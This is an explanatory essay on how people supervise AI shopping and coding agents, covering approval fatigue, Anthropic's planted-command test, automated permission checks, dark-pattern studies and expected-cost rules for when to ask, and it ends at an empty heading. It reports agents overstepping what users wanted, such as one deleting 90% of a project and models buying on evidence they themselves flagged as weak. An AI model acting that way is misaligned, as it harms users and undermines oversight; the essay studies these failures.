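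A publisher can see that a subscriber hasn't logged in for two months and ask whether they still want to pay. An agent that buys overpriced coffee leaves no obvious sign like this, because its owner still drinks the coffee. Replacing the payment card would make the owner decide whether to keep the agent, but wouldn't prompt them to review what it had bought.

Unlike a toll account, an agent can compare prices before every purchase, including small ones that no person would bother to check. If agents do this well, sellers may find it harder to raise prices on inattentive customers, and automatic payment could lead to lower prices, the reverse of the pattern Finkelstein found. For that to happen, agents would have to keep comparing prices long after their owners stopped checking that they do.

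## How closely do people supervise AI agents?

Shopping agents are so new that little is known about how people supervise them. Programmers have used coding agents for longer. These agents write and change software on the user's computer, and they usually ask permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says these requests can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

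### Ninety-three approvals out of a hundred

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate that high means many users approve requests without reading them.

People may well approve agents' requests without checking them, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 70 of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads every request and makes no mistakes will refuse all 70 and approve the other 930, or 93%. A reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random will also approve 93%, but will stop only about five of the wrong ones, or 7%.

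An approval rate is more informative when the agent's error rate is known. In Visa's tests of shopping agents, up to 23% of runs ended in a wrong purchase. If shoppers approved 93 of every 100 runs at that error rate, they would refuse seven, and so catch at most seven of the 23 wrong purchases, or about 30%. Anthropic gives no error rate for Claude Code's everyday requests, so the rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

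Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. So they do object to some of what they are shown, though part of the gap is probably because users can reject a perfectly safe plan when they would rather do the job another way.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer requests. Anthropic found that 62% had switched off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The approval rate excludes everything that ran without a prompt.

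### A planted dangerous command

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are wrong, so Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%.

The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The difference may reflect approval fatigue, but the later figure includes only people who had already answered 50 prompts, and they may have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear.

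The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk and wanted to finish a paid job. People protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic had a reason to publish a low figure because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. With auto mode on, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

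The automated check can also be wrong about what a user has agreed to. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite a shared copy. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

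### From approving to interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs that Claude Code's users move towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.)

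Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee agents but haven't necessarily stopped overseeing them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some increase in interruptions was likely anyway, because users can only interrupt an agent that is running, and one waiting for approval has already stopped. People who disliked Claude Code also presumably left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

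Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In about 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Developers mostly remember intervening over the direction of the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. When asked why they had intervened, 65% chose the agent misunderstanding the task or heading the wrong way, 51% chose it changing more than they had asked for, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

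Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching at the right moment. A programmer may have several minutes to notice that an agent is rewriting the wrong file, but a payment goes through in seconds. Geoffrey Fowler had walked away from the computer when Operator spent $31 on eggs for him.

### Supervising Operator on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision in a setting much closer to shopping. They built 16 websites that resembled popular shops, social networks and video services. Each site had one task, such as buying a product or subscribing to a creator, and one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make.

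They first sent six agents through the sites alone. Four were general-purpose AI models connected to a browser, and the other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were built to operate a computer. All six resisted false urgency, shaming and claims about a product's popularity, but they rarely mentioned the manipulation in their reasoning. Often they had just picked the first or cheapest suitable item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a second copy of the product in the basket but checked out anyway.

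Operator did best. It avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five.

The researchers then recruited 22 people, who did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns. Supervising meant watching a recording of Operator at work. Participants could pause it, let it play to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement. About 11 people therefore did each task in each condition. These are the shares who avoided the manipulation on seven of the sites:

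| Manipulation | Person alone | Person supervising | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
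| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their task-by-task figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation whether or not they were supervising, and in the remaining two, people did worse when supervising. These two declines mean little, because the groups were so small that one person changes the result by about nine percentage points.

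These comparisons are between supervised agents and people working alone, so they don't show that a supervised Operator did better than Operator by itself. Operator had already avoided the manipulation or stopped to ask on every site. On the 11 sites where it avoided the manipulation, its supervisor could succeed just by letting the recording play.

The five sites where Operator stopped are a better test of the human supervisor, and they had the five lowest success rates under supervision. On average across those sites, 54% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone. Supervising seems to have helped, but almost half of the supervisors were still manipulated even though the agent had stopped to ask them.

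Some of the successes also had little to do with spotting manipulation. Participants often ended a task because Operator did something they hadn't expected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the dark pattern, but a real shopper who did so would still need to buy the product.

Supervising an agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they hadn't noticed anything manipulative after 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but the interviews help to explain it. Four people said they had looked only at the item Operator picked. One accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had done something, and eight said they often missed actions while switching between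 its written plan and the web page.

A shopper supervising an agent in this way may approve a reasonable product without seeing the better one beside it. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real purchases, since the participants used fictional details and watched recordings.

### Why people say they stop checking

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

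These answers describe what people believe, or would like to believe, about themselves. They are much more favorable than the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers, although the two groups were doing different work. Salerno and colleagues also mention *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a comparison of permission designs with 113 participants in which a human had explicitly approved most of the agent's overreaching actions.

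The most common complaints were that requests took too much time and that there were too many of them. One interviewee said there was no point using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there was no way to go through all the requests. However, 77% of participants said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests.

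Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard similar reasons from 12 regular users of AI, some of whom used it mainly for writing or study. Participants accepted work without much checking when they were in a hurry, when little depended on the result, or when the AI had done well before. Some had chosen to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had been doing so, including one who started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

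Users can't always tell from an approval request what the agent will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, most prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line. Even a professional may not be able to predict the result from this. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action, but the agent did something other than what they expected.

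People who carefully check what an agent produces can still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which isn't a significant difference. A shopper could similarly check every bag of groceries at the door but never read the payment screen, and so miss the delivery membership that came with the order.

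Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might increase both the number of problems they hear about and the number of requests they approve. Developers who inspected diffs, which list what has changed in a file, reported fewer careless approvals of destructive commands and three other kinds of action.

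### Checking without finding the mistake

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that recorded what people did. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers warned all participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

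Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with usable results, or 39%. They usually didn't suspect the ones they missed, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory test, for example by running the program again or asking the agent to review its own work. This extra checking produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't see what the evidence meant.

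One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could easily miss this error if they only reran the supplied example or tested a cancelled charge. They had to test a refund to find it. Similarly, a shopper who carefully checks the price, quantity and address but not the delivery date won't discover that a birthday present is due two days after the party.

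Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many mistakes people fixed.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

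### Two hundred and ninety reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were confirmed incidents in which agents had overwritten, deleted or leaked something, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. (A few reports involved both.)

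In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another case, the approval prompt showed a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script but gave no indication of what the script contained, so even a user who read the whole prompt could not have learned from it what they were approving.

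Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports they analyzed fit this explanation but can't show how common the problem is, because people tend to post when they lose files rather than when a prompt prevents the loss, and nobody counted the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm. The same analysis found errors by the AI model in 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software in 218, so more attentive users would have solved at most part of the problem.

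### From programmers to shoppers

Anthropic warns that its findings about Claude Code may not generalise to other products, and shopping differs from programming in several relevant ways. The number of requests should be less of a problem in shopping, because a user who approves one purchase a week would take nearly a year to reach the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. This advantage disappears if the agent asks for approval of every item.

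Shoppers can also read what they are approving, and they know more about the taste and quantity they want than a programmer knows about an unfamiliar command. They are also spending their own money. One of Tang and colleagues' participants refused to let an agent help with shopping for that reason, although what people say in an interview may not predict what they do after an agent has placed twenty orders correctly.

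Shoppers compare less favorably with programmers when a purchase has technical requirements. Someone buying a television that must play old family videos is much like the beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who didn't know which test would expose the mistake. The shopper also usually has to approve the television before trying it, whereas programmers can at least run the code before accepting it.

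People gave reasons for not checking such as hurry, low stakes and past success. These have little to do with programming and probably apply to shoppers too. The evidence from programmers is a poor guide to what share of bad purchases shoppers would catch, but it is more useful for predicting which ones they would catch. Shoppers will probably catch obvious errors much more often than errors that only a particular check would expose.

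## When should an agent stop and ask before buying?

An agent that could predict which mistakes its owner would notice could ask only about purchases where the owner is likely to catch one. It would also have to allow for owners sometimes refusing good purchases. For example, a compatible printer cartridge can look like an error if the brand is unfamiliar.

### A rule for a single purchase

Six quantities determine whether a question is worth asking:

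- q is the chance that the purchase is wrong.
- d is the shopper's catch rate.
- L is the loss from a wrong purchase, after any refund.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly the shopper's time.
- f is the chance that the shopper refuses a good purchase.
- V is what a good purchase is worth to the shopper, over and above its price.

If the agent buys without asking, the shopper gains V when the purchase is right and loses L when it is wrong. The average outcome is (1 − q) × V − q × L. If the agent asks first, the shopper pays c every time, gains V only from the good purchases they don't refuse, and loses L only on the wrong ones they miss. That averages (1 − q) × (1 − f) × V − q × (1 − d) × L − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that the agent should ask when:

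q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × V

The left side is the average loss that the question prevents. The right side is the shopper's time plus the average value of the good purchases they turn down.

Suppose an agent is about to order a $40 desk lamp, and there is a one in ten chance that it is the wrong one, perhaps because it takes an unusual bulb. Returning it costs $8 in postage and takes half an hour, which is worth $12 at $24 an hour, so the loss from a wrong purchase, L, is $20. Reading the confirmation prompt takes 30 seconds, worth 20 cents at the same rate. The right lamp is worth $50 to the shopper, so the gain from a good purchase, V, is $10. When asked, the shopper refuses 2% of good purchases.

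With a catch rate of 0.8, asking prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $20, or $1.60. Asking costs 20 cents in time and an average of 0.9 × 0.02 × $10, or 18 cents, in lost good purchases. The agent should ask, because the shopper comes out $1.22 ahead on average.

The catch rate might fall to 0.1 if the prompt doesn't mention the bulb. With the same lamp, price and agent error rate, asking would then prevent an average loss of only 20 cents but still cost 38 cents, so the agent should buy without asking.

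The break-even catch rate for this lamp is 19%. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6%, though they were checking commands rather than purchases. A shopper with a catch rate that low would be better off if the agent didn't ask.

If the agent skips the question, the lamp is still wrong one time in ten. A low catch rate may be a good reason to rewrite the prompt, or to have the agent look up the bulb before it orders. The return policy matters too. If the lamp were a final sale and the wrong one were useless to the shopper, L would be $40. Even with a catch rate of 0.1, the question would then be just worth asking, because it would save an expected 40 cents and cost 38.

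### Buying, asking or doing nothing

The rule applies expected utility, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used this approach to decide when software should act for people. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the email a person had open and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

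Horvitz gave each action two values, one for when the person wanted the service and one for when they didn't. Acting without asking is best when the person wants the service and worst when they don't, and asking usually falls in between. The system picks the action with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves.

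The same method adds a third choice to the lamp example, which is to buy nothing. The best choice then depends on the chance that the lamp is wrong:

| Catch rate | Buy without asking | Ask first | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Below 2.5% | 2.5% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 0.1 | Below 18% | 18% to 35% | Above 35% |

If a shopper rarely catches mistakes, asking them before buying helps only when the chance that the agent has picked the wrong item falls within a narrow range. If the chance is lower, the agent may as well buy the item, and if it is higher, the agent should look for another one.

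Horvitz also pointed out that the thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher then. A wrong purchase is harder to undo than an unwanted calendar window, which closes with one click.

LookOut's questions had another advantage over most purchase prompts, which is that they were about what the person wanted, and people nearly always know that. A prompt to approve a lamp is partly about the lamp, and the shopper may know nothing about its bulb. By this reasoning, "black or white?" can be a much better question than "buy this lamp?", because the shopper is almost certain to answer it correctly.

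### When more questions catch fewer mistakes

So far the catch rate has been constant, but attention declines as prompts repeat. Suppose a household's agent makes 100 purchases a month. Twenty are risky, such as clothes and electronics, and four of those are wrong. The other 80 are routine reorders, and one of those is wrong. Assume the catch rate starts at 80% and falls by half a percentage point for every prompt the household gets in a month.

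| Policy | Prompts | Catch rate | Mistakes among those purchases | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 100 | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Ask about the 20 risky purchases | 20 | 70% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Ask about 20 purchases at random | 20 | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |

Asking only about risky purchases catches nearly twice as many mistakes as asking about every purchase, with a fifth of the prompts. But this works only if the agent can tell which purchases are risky. If it chooses at random, it does best by asking about 80 of the 100 purchases, which catches 1.6 mistakes.

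The advantage of asking selectively also depends on how steeply attention falls, and the security experiments don't give a rate for purchases. If the catch rate fell only to 65% with 100 prompts, it would be 77% with 20. Asking about everything would then catch about 3.3 mistakes, slightly more than the 3.1 from asking selectively. The household would have to decide whether catching another 0.2 of a mistake was worth answering 80 more prompts.

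A designer who considers each question separately will tend to build an agent that asks too many. Suppose the household already gets prompts for its 20 risky purchases, and the agent could also ask about a $40 item with a 4% chance of being wrong. Using the lamp's other figures, the extra question would save about 56 cents and cost 39 cents on its own. It would also make the household half a percentage point less likely to catch each of the four mistakes among the risky purchases. At $20 a mistake, that adds 40 cents to the cost, which then exceeds the saving.

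*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the software asked for confirmation on 64% to 72% of all actions. However, the study had no human participants, and it assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it.

### Checkpoints in a longer task

An agent that fills a basket or plans a trip takes many steps before it pays, and an early error can spoil everything after it. The agent could stop and ask after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses the stopping points to save the user as much time as possible.

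In an initial study, eight people each supervised existing agents on five tasks, including filling an online basket with pizza ingredients and booking a hotel. In one case, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screen showed July 9. People mostly dealt with errors in the same four stages: they checked the final result, read through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. They reached the correction stage in 33 of the 40 tasks. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

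The model turns these stages into an expected time. Each step has its own chance of being right, and once one step goes wrong, the model counts every later step as wrong too. Let T(i, j) be the expected time to finish the task if the user has already verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let B(i) be the smallest T(i, j) for any choice of j, meaning the expected time with the best schedule from step i onwards. Then:

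T(i, j) = time to confirm + P(no error between i and j) × B(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + B(m − 1)]

If everything up to step j is right, the user carries on from j. If the first error is at step m, the user diagnoses it, corrects it and redoes the work, and can then rely only on the steps before m. The equation is recursive because the best plan at each point depends on the best plan for the steps after it. A computer solves it by starting at the last step and working backwards.

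Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task. The steps have a 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% chance of being right, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, they check after steps 2, 3 and 5 under the published schedule.

The last two steps show why skipping a check can save time. (The time to correct an error makes no difference to the schedule, so these figures leave it out.) A step checked on its own takes 1.53 units on average. One unit is for the check, and 15% of the time the user also spends two units finding and redoing an error before checking again. Checking steps 4 and 5 separately therefore takes 3.06 units. Checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, because the single check usually finds nothing wrong, and that outweighs the extra work when step 4 has failed. (Worked by hand, the printed equation also favours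 skipping the check after step 3, so the published schedule may come from a slightly different calculation.)

### Forty-eight people with a simulated agent

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent as it shopped in 8 steps, edited images in 12, and played the cooking video game *Overcooked* in 16. Participants supervised each kind of task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

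Checkpoints cut the average time from about 265 seconds to 229, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was largest for shopping (17.44%) and smallest for image editing (7.46%). The benefit came almost entirely from early errors, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29%, compared with 2% for errors in the middle. When the error came late, checkpoints added 4.5% to the time. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

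The estimated saving is probably too high for everyday use, because all the timed comparisons used tasks that contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would contain none, and in those an intermediate check only adds time. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, and in the model, people recognise an error whenever they check. If they miss some, as shoppers do, a checkpoint saves less time than the model predicts.

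The exact position of the checks may not matter much. In a separate simulation, the researchers compared their schedule with simpler policies that placed checks at random. The schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these, so a developer who chooses roughly the right number of checks could get most of the benefit.

Participants also misjudged where they needed checks. They expected few errors in the shopping task because it seemed easy, and were annoyed when the agent made mistakes. One participant wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for adding groceries to a basket.

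### What happens as agents improve

More accurate agents need fewer checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule of checks for a 16-step image-editing task at different levels of accuracy. When each step had at most a 70% chance of being right, the best schedule included a check after nearly every step. The number of checks dropped quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

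An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 15% chance of making at least one error in 16 steps, so that final check can still catch many errors. Because the model always includes the check, it can't be used to decide when an agent should stop asking altogether, but the rule for a single purchase can. If a 15% chance of error applied to the $40 lamp, the agent should ask before buying when the shopper catches 80% of mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of an error falls to 1.6%, and the agent should buy the lamp without asking.

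People may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer, which would make asking worthwhile less often. If people catch only 10% of mistakes, the agent shouldn't ask about the lamp even when it has a 15% chance of being wrong. But for a non-refundable $2,000 holiday with a 1.6% chance of error, asking would still prevent an average loss of $3.20, far more than the time spent reading the screen is worth. An accurate agent would therefore ask mostly about purchases where a mistake would be expensive.

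The model includes only time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk in future versions. They also suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Their accuracy rates came from agents available in 2025, so newer agents would probably need fewer checks than the participants had.

### A good match is not permission to buy

The rule and the checkpoint model both base the decision to ask on costs, but people may disagree with them about when an agent should ask. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) compares people's judgments on this with those of AI models. The three researchers work at the research arm of the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO.

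The study used 270 written cases, two-thirds about clothes and the rest about hotel rooms. Each centred on a concern from real customer reviews, such as narrow shoes or noisy rooms. A card showed the shopper's history and request, the product, the return policy, the stock level and the price compared with the shopper's limit. Fifteen people imagined being the shopper and chose whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. One person labelled all 270 cases and the others labelled 60 each.

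In the researchers' starting case, the product suited the shopper, the reviews settled the shopper's concern, the price was normal, returns were allowed and there was no hurry. They then changed one thing at a time. In some versions, the reviews disagreed about the fit or did not mention it, or the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. In others, the product was sold without returns, nearly sold out, or offered at a suspiciously low price by a seller with no ratings. A few cases combined two or more of these changes.

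Even in the most favourable case, people chose to let the agent buy automatically in only 26 of 63 labels. In 33 they wanted it to confirm first, and in four they didn't want it to buy. People agreed most about final sales, where nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first. They disagreed most about price and about products that didn't match the shopper's taste.

The researchers gave the same cases to 16 AI models from four companies, with instructions that ranged from "ask me if there is any doubt" to "just buy the best match". When the evidence was missing or contradictory, the models almost never bought under the most cautious wording, but held back only about 60% of the time under the most permissive. Some smaller models given the most permissive wording bought every time. In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model had itself recorded the gap or contradiction.

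Price also had little effect on the models' decisions as long as it stayed below the shopper's limit. Under the three more permissive instructions, they bought in 91% to 99% of otherwise favourable cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. When the price was 20% over the limit, they almost never bought. The limit therefore prevented most overspending, but it didn't make the models more cautious about expensive purchases below it. With a $100 limit, for example, they would be about as likely to buy at $90 as at $12, although under the expected-cost rule the $90 purchase is much more likely to justify a question.

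The models' decisions differed most from the human labels on final sales. Under the most permissive instruction, the models held back from buying only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of non-refundable hotel rooms.

### A second model that checks the evidence

One remedy is to use software separate from the agent to determine when it should ask. Shimizu and colleagues added a second, cheaper model that was given only the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information didn't resolve the concern, the agent had to ask the shopper instead of buying.

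The check by an independent second model stopped every purchase on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agent had asked before every purchase. Only 2% of the purchases with good evidence led to a needless question. Relying on each agent's own reading of the evidence would have stopped only 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, so the second model's independence mattered.

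The result may not carry over to real shops. The researchers wrote the gaps into the product descriptions, and a second model can find a missing detail more easily on a short card than on a cluttered page. The result also doesn't account for price, taste or the return policy. The low number of questions isn't entirely an advantage, because in the most favourable case the check added none, even though 33 of the 63 labels indicated that one was needed.

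### Learning one person's limit

Because people disagreed so much, the researchers tested whether software could learn where each person draws the line. They trained a simple statistical model on a person's labels and had it predict that person's answers to other cases. After 30 to 40 labels, the model was right about 79% of the time for the median person, with individual results ranging from 61% to 93%. Always guessing a person's most common answer was right 68% of the time. Models trained on other people's labels did much worse than models trained on the person's own.

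At 79% accuracy, the agent would still often buy without asking when the shopper wanted a say. In the version that best balanced the two kinds of error, about 35% of the purchases the agent would have made automatically were ones the person wanted to approve or refuse. Collecting the labels also takes time. At one question a week, 30 to 40 answers would take seven to nine months, unless the agent used invented examples to speed things up.

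What the software learned about clothes did not help it with hotels. For the one person who labelled every case, it chose the correct answer out of three in 83% to 91% of cases of the kind it had learned from, but in only 31% or 32% of cases of the other kind, about the same as random guessing.

In a further test, the researchers turned each person's labels into a short list of rules and gave it to the agents. Without the rules, the agents bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed it. With the rules, this fell to 11% to 48%. The researchers derived the rules from the same cases they used for the test, so the agents would probably do worse with new purchases. The results also may not apply to rules that people write for themselves.

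The human labels have serious limits as a standard. The 15 labellers came from the researchers' professional and academic network, and two were authors of the paper, although excluding them didn't change the main results. The labellers were playing a role and had no money at stake. Agreement between them was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shimizu and colleagues argue that at least some of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, because pure noise couldn't be predicted from a person's other answers. But nobody labelled the same case twice, so the study can't show how stable anyone's limit is.

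### What shoppers say they would allow

Surveys reach far more people than the 15 in that study, but their results range from 6% to 69% depending on the question. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) had the largest sample, 25,590 people in 16 countries. The 69% figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, covered by ConsumerAffairs (2026). The research firm Gartner (2026) published a much smaller US survey, and PwC surveyed New Zealanders who already used AI for shopping. Three more surveys appear in Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control*, IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026) and etailment's *Händler-KI* (2026).

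| Who paid | Where the result appears | What people would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, a consultancy | Wright and colleagues | An agent that buys on its own within set boundaries | 9% |
| Gartner | Gartner | AI making the purchase decision, in the most accepted categories | 11% |
| Omnisend, an email marketing company | Practical Ecommerce | "Fully comfortable" with AI completing purchases | 8% |
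| Signicat, which sells identity checks | IT-Online | AI making a small purchase | 19% |
| Signicat | IT-Online | AI making a high-value purchase | 8% |
| PwC, a consultancy | PwC | "Comfortable" with agents completing purchases | 31% |
| KPMG, a consultancy | etailment | An agent's help with paying for a smartphone | 45% |
| Croud, a marketing agency | ConsumerAffairs | AI buying something without approval of that purchase | 69% |

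Question wording explains much of the spread. Someone who would let an agent reorder only washing powder could count towards Croud's 69% and still say they weren't "fully comfortable" with AI completing purchases. Two PYMNTS reports also differ. One found that 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, while *Holiday Retail's AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy* put the share who would let one "shop and buy for them" at 24%. The second question doesn't rule out the consumer giving final approval.

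Every sponsor has a commercial interest in the subject. Croud works for brands that want to reach shoppers through AI, and it gave no detailed dates or margin of error. Signicat and SEON, a fraud-prevention company, both benefit if businesses worry about who is authorising a purchase. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 50% of the 2,026 US adults SEON surveyed were uncomfortable with agents using their card details. Sponsorship doesn't neatly predict the results, though. Accenture advises companies on selling through agents, yet its figure for fully autonomous buying is among the lowest.

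Most of these surveys, like Visa's, found that people are happier to delegate the search than the payment. In Accenture's survey, 74% would have an agent carry out specific tasks, such as reordering or negotiating a deal, but only 32% would let it choose what to buy, even if they could approve the choice before payment. Forrester, a research firm, surveyed adults in the US, the UK and Canada in April 2026. Its *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters were uncomfortable with autonomous payment, even if they could set spending limits and rules first.

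Averages also hide large differences between people. Practical Ecommerce reports that in a US survey by the research firm Ipsos, 27% of Generation Z said they would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of people born between 1946 and 1980. Ipsos reports in its own summary that most Americans would limit agents to smaller purchases or pre-approved brands.

Some survey answers fit the expected-cost rule. People are more willing to delegate a purchase if it is small or can be returned. According to Retail Dive, the advertising company RTB House found that about a third of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 for them, and 42% would if they could return the purchase within seven days. In SEON's survey, 42% said that being able to reverse mistakes would increase their trust. Amazon already gives customers 24 hours to cancel an order its assistant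 placed automatically, which reduces the loss from a mistake if they notice it in time.

Other answers fit the rule less well. Wright and colleagues found that people hold on to choices with personal meaning even when those choices are easy. One person they interviewed would happily let an agent buy detergent and plane tickets, but wanted to pick the hotel room and airline seat themselves. An agent may be bad at predicting which room someone will like, in which case q is high and the agent would already ask under the rule. But some people enjoy choosing, or want the final say whether or not it prevents mistakes.

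The rule counts a question only as a cost, so it leaves out the value to the shopper of having the final say. With a catch rate of 0.1, meaning the question stops one wrong lamp in ten, asking about the $40 lamp made the shopper 18 cents worse off on average. If the shopper would pay more than 18 cents for the final say, the agent should still ask.

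## What makes an approval screen work?

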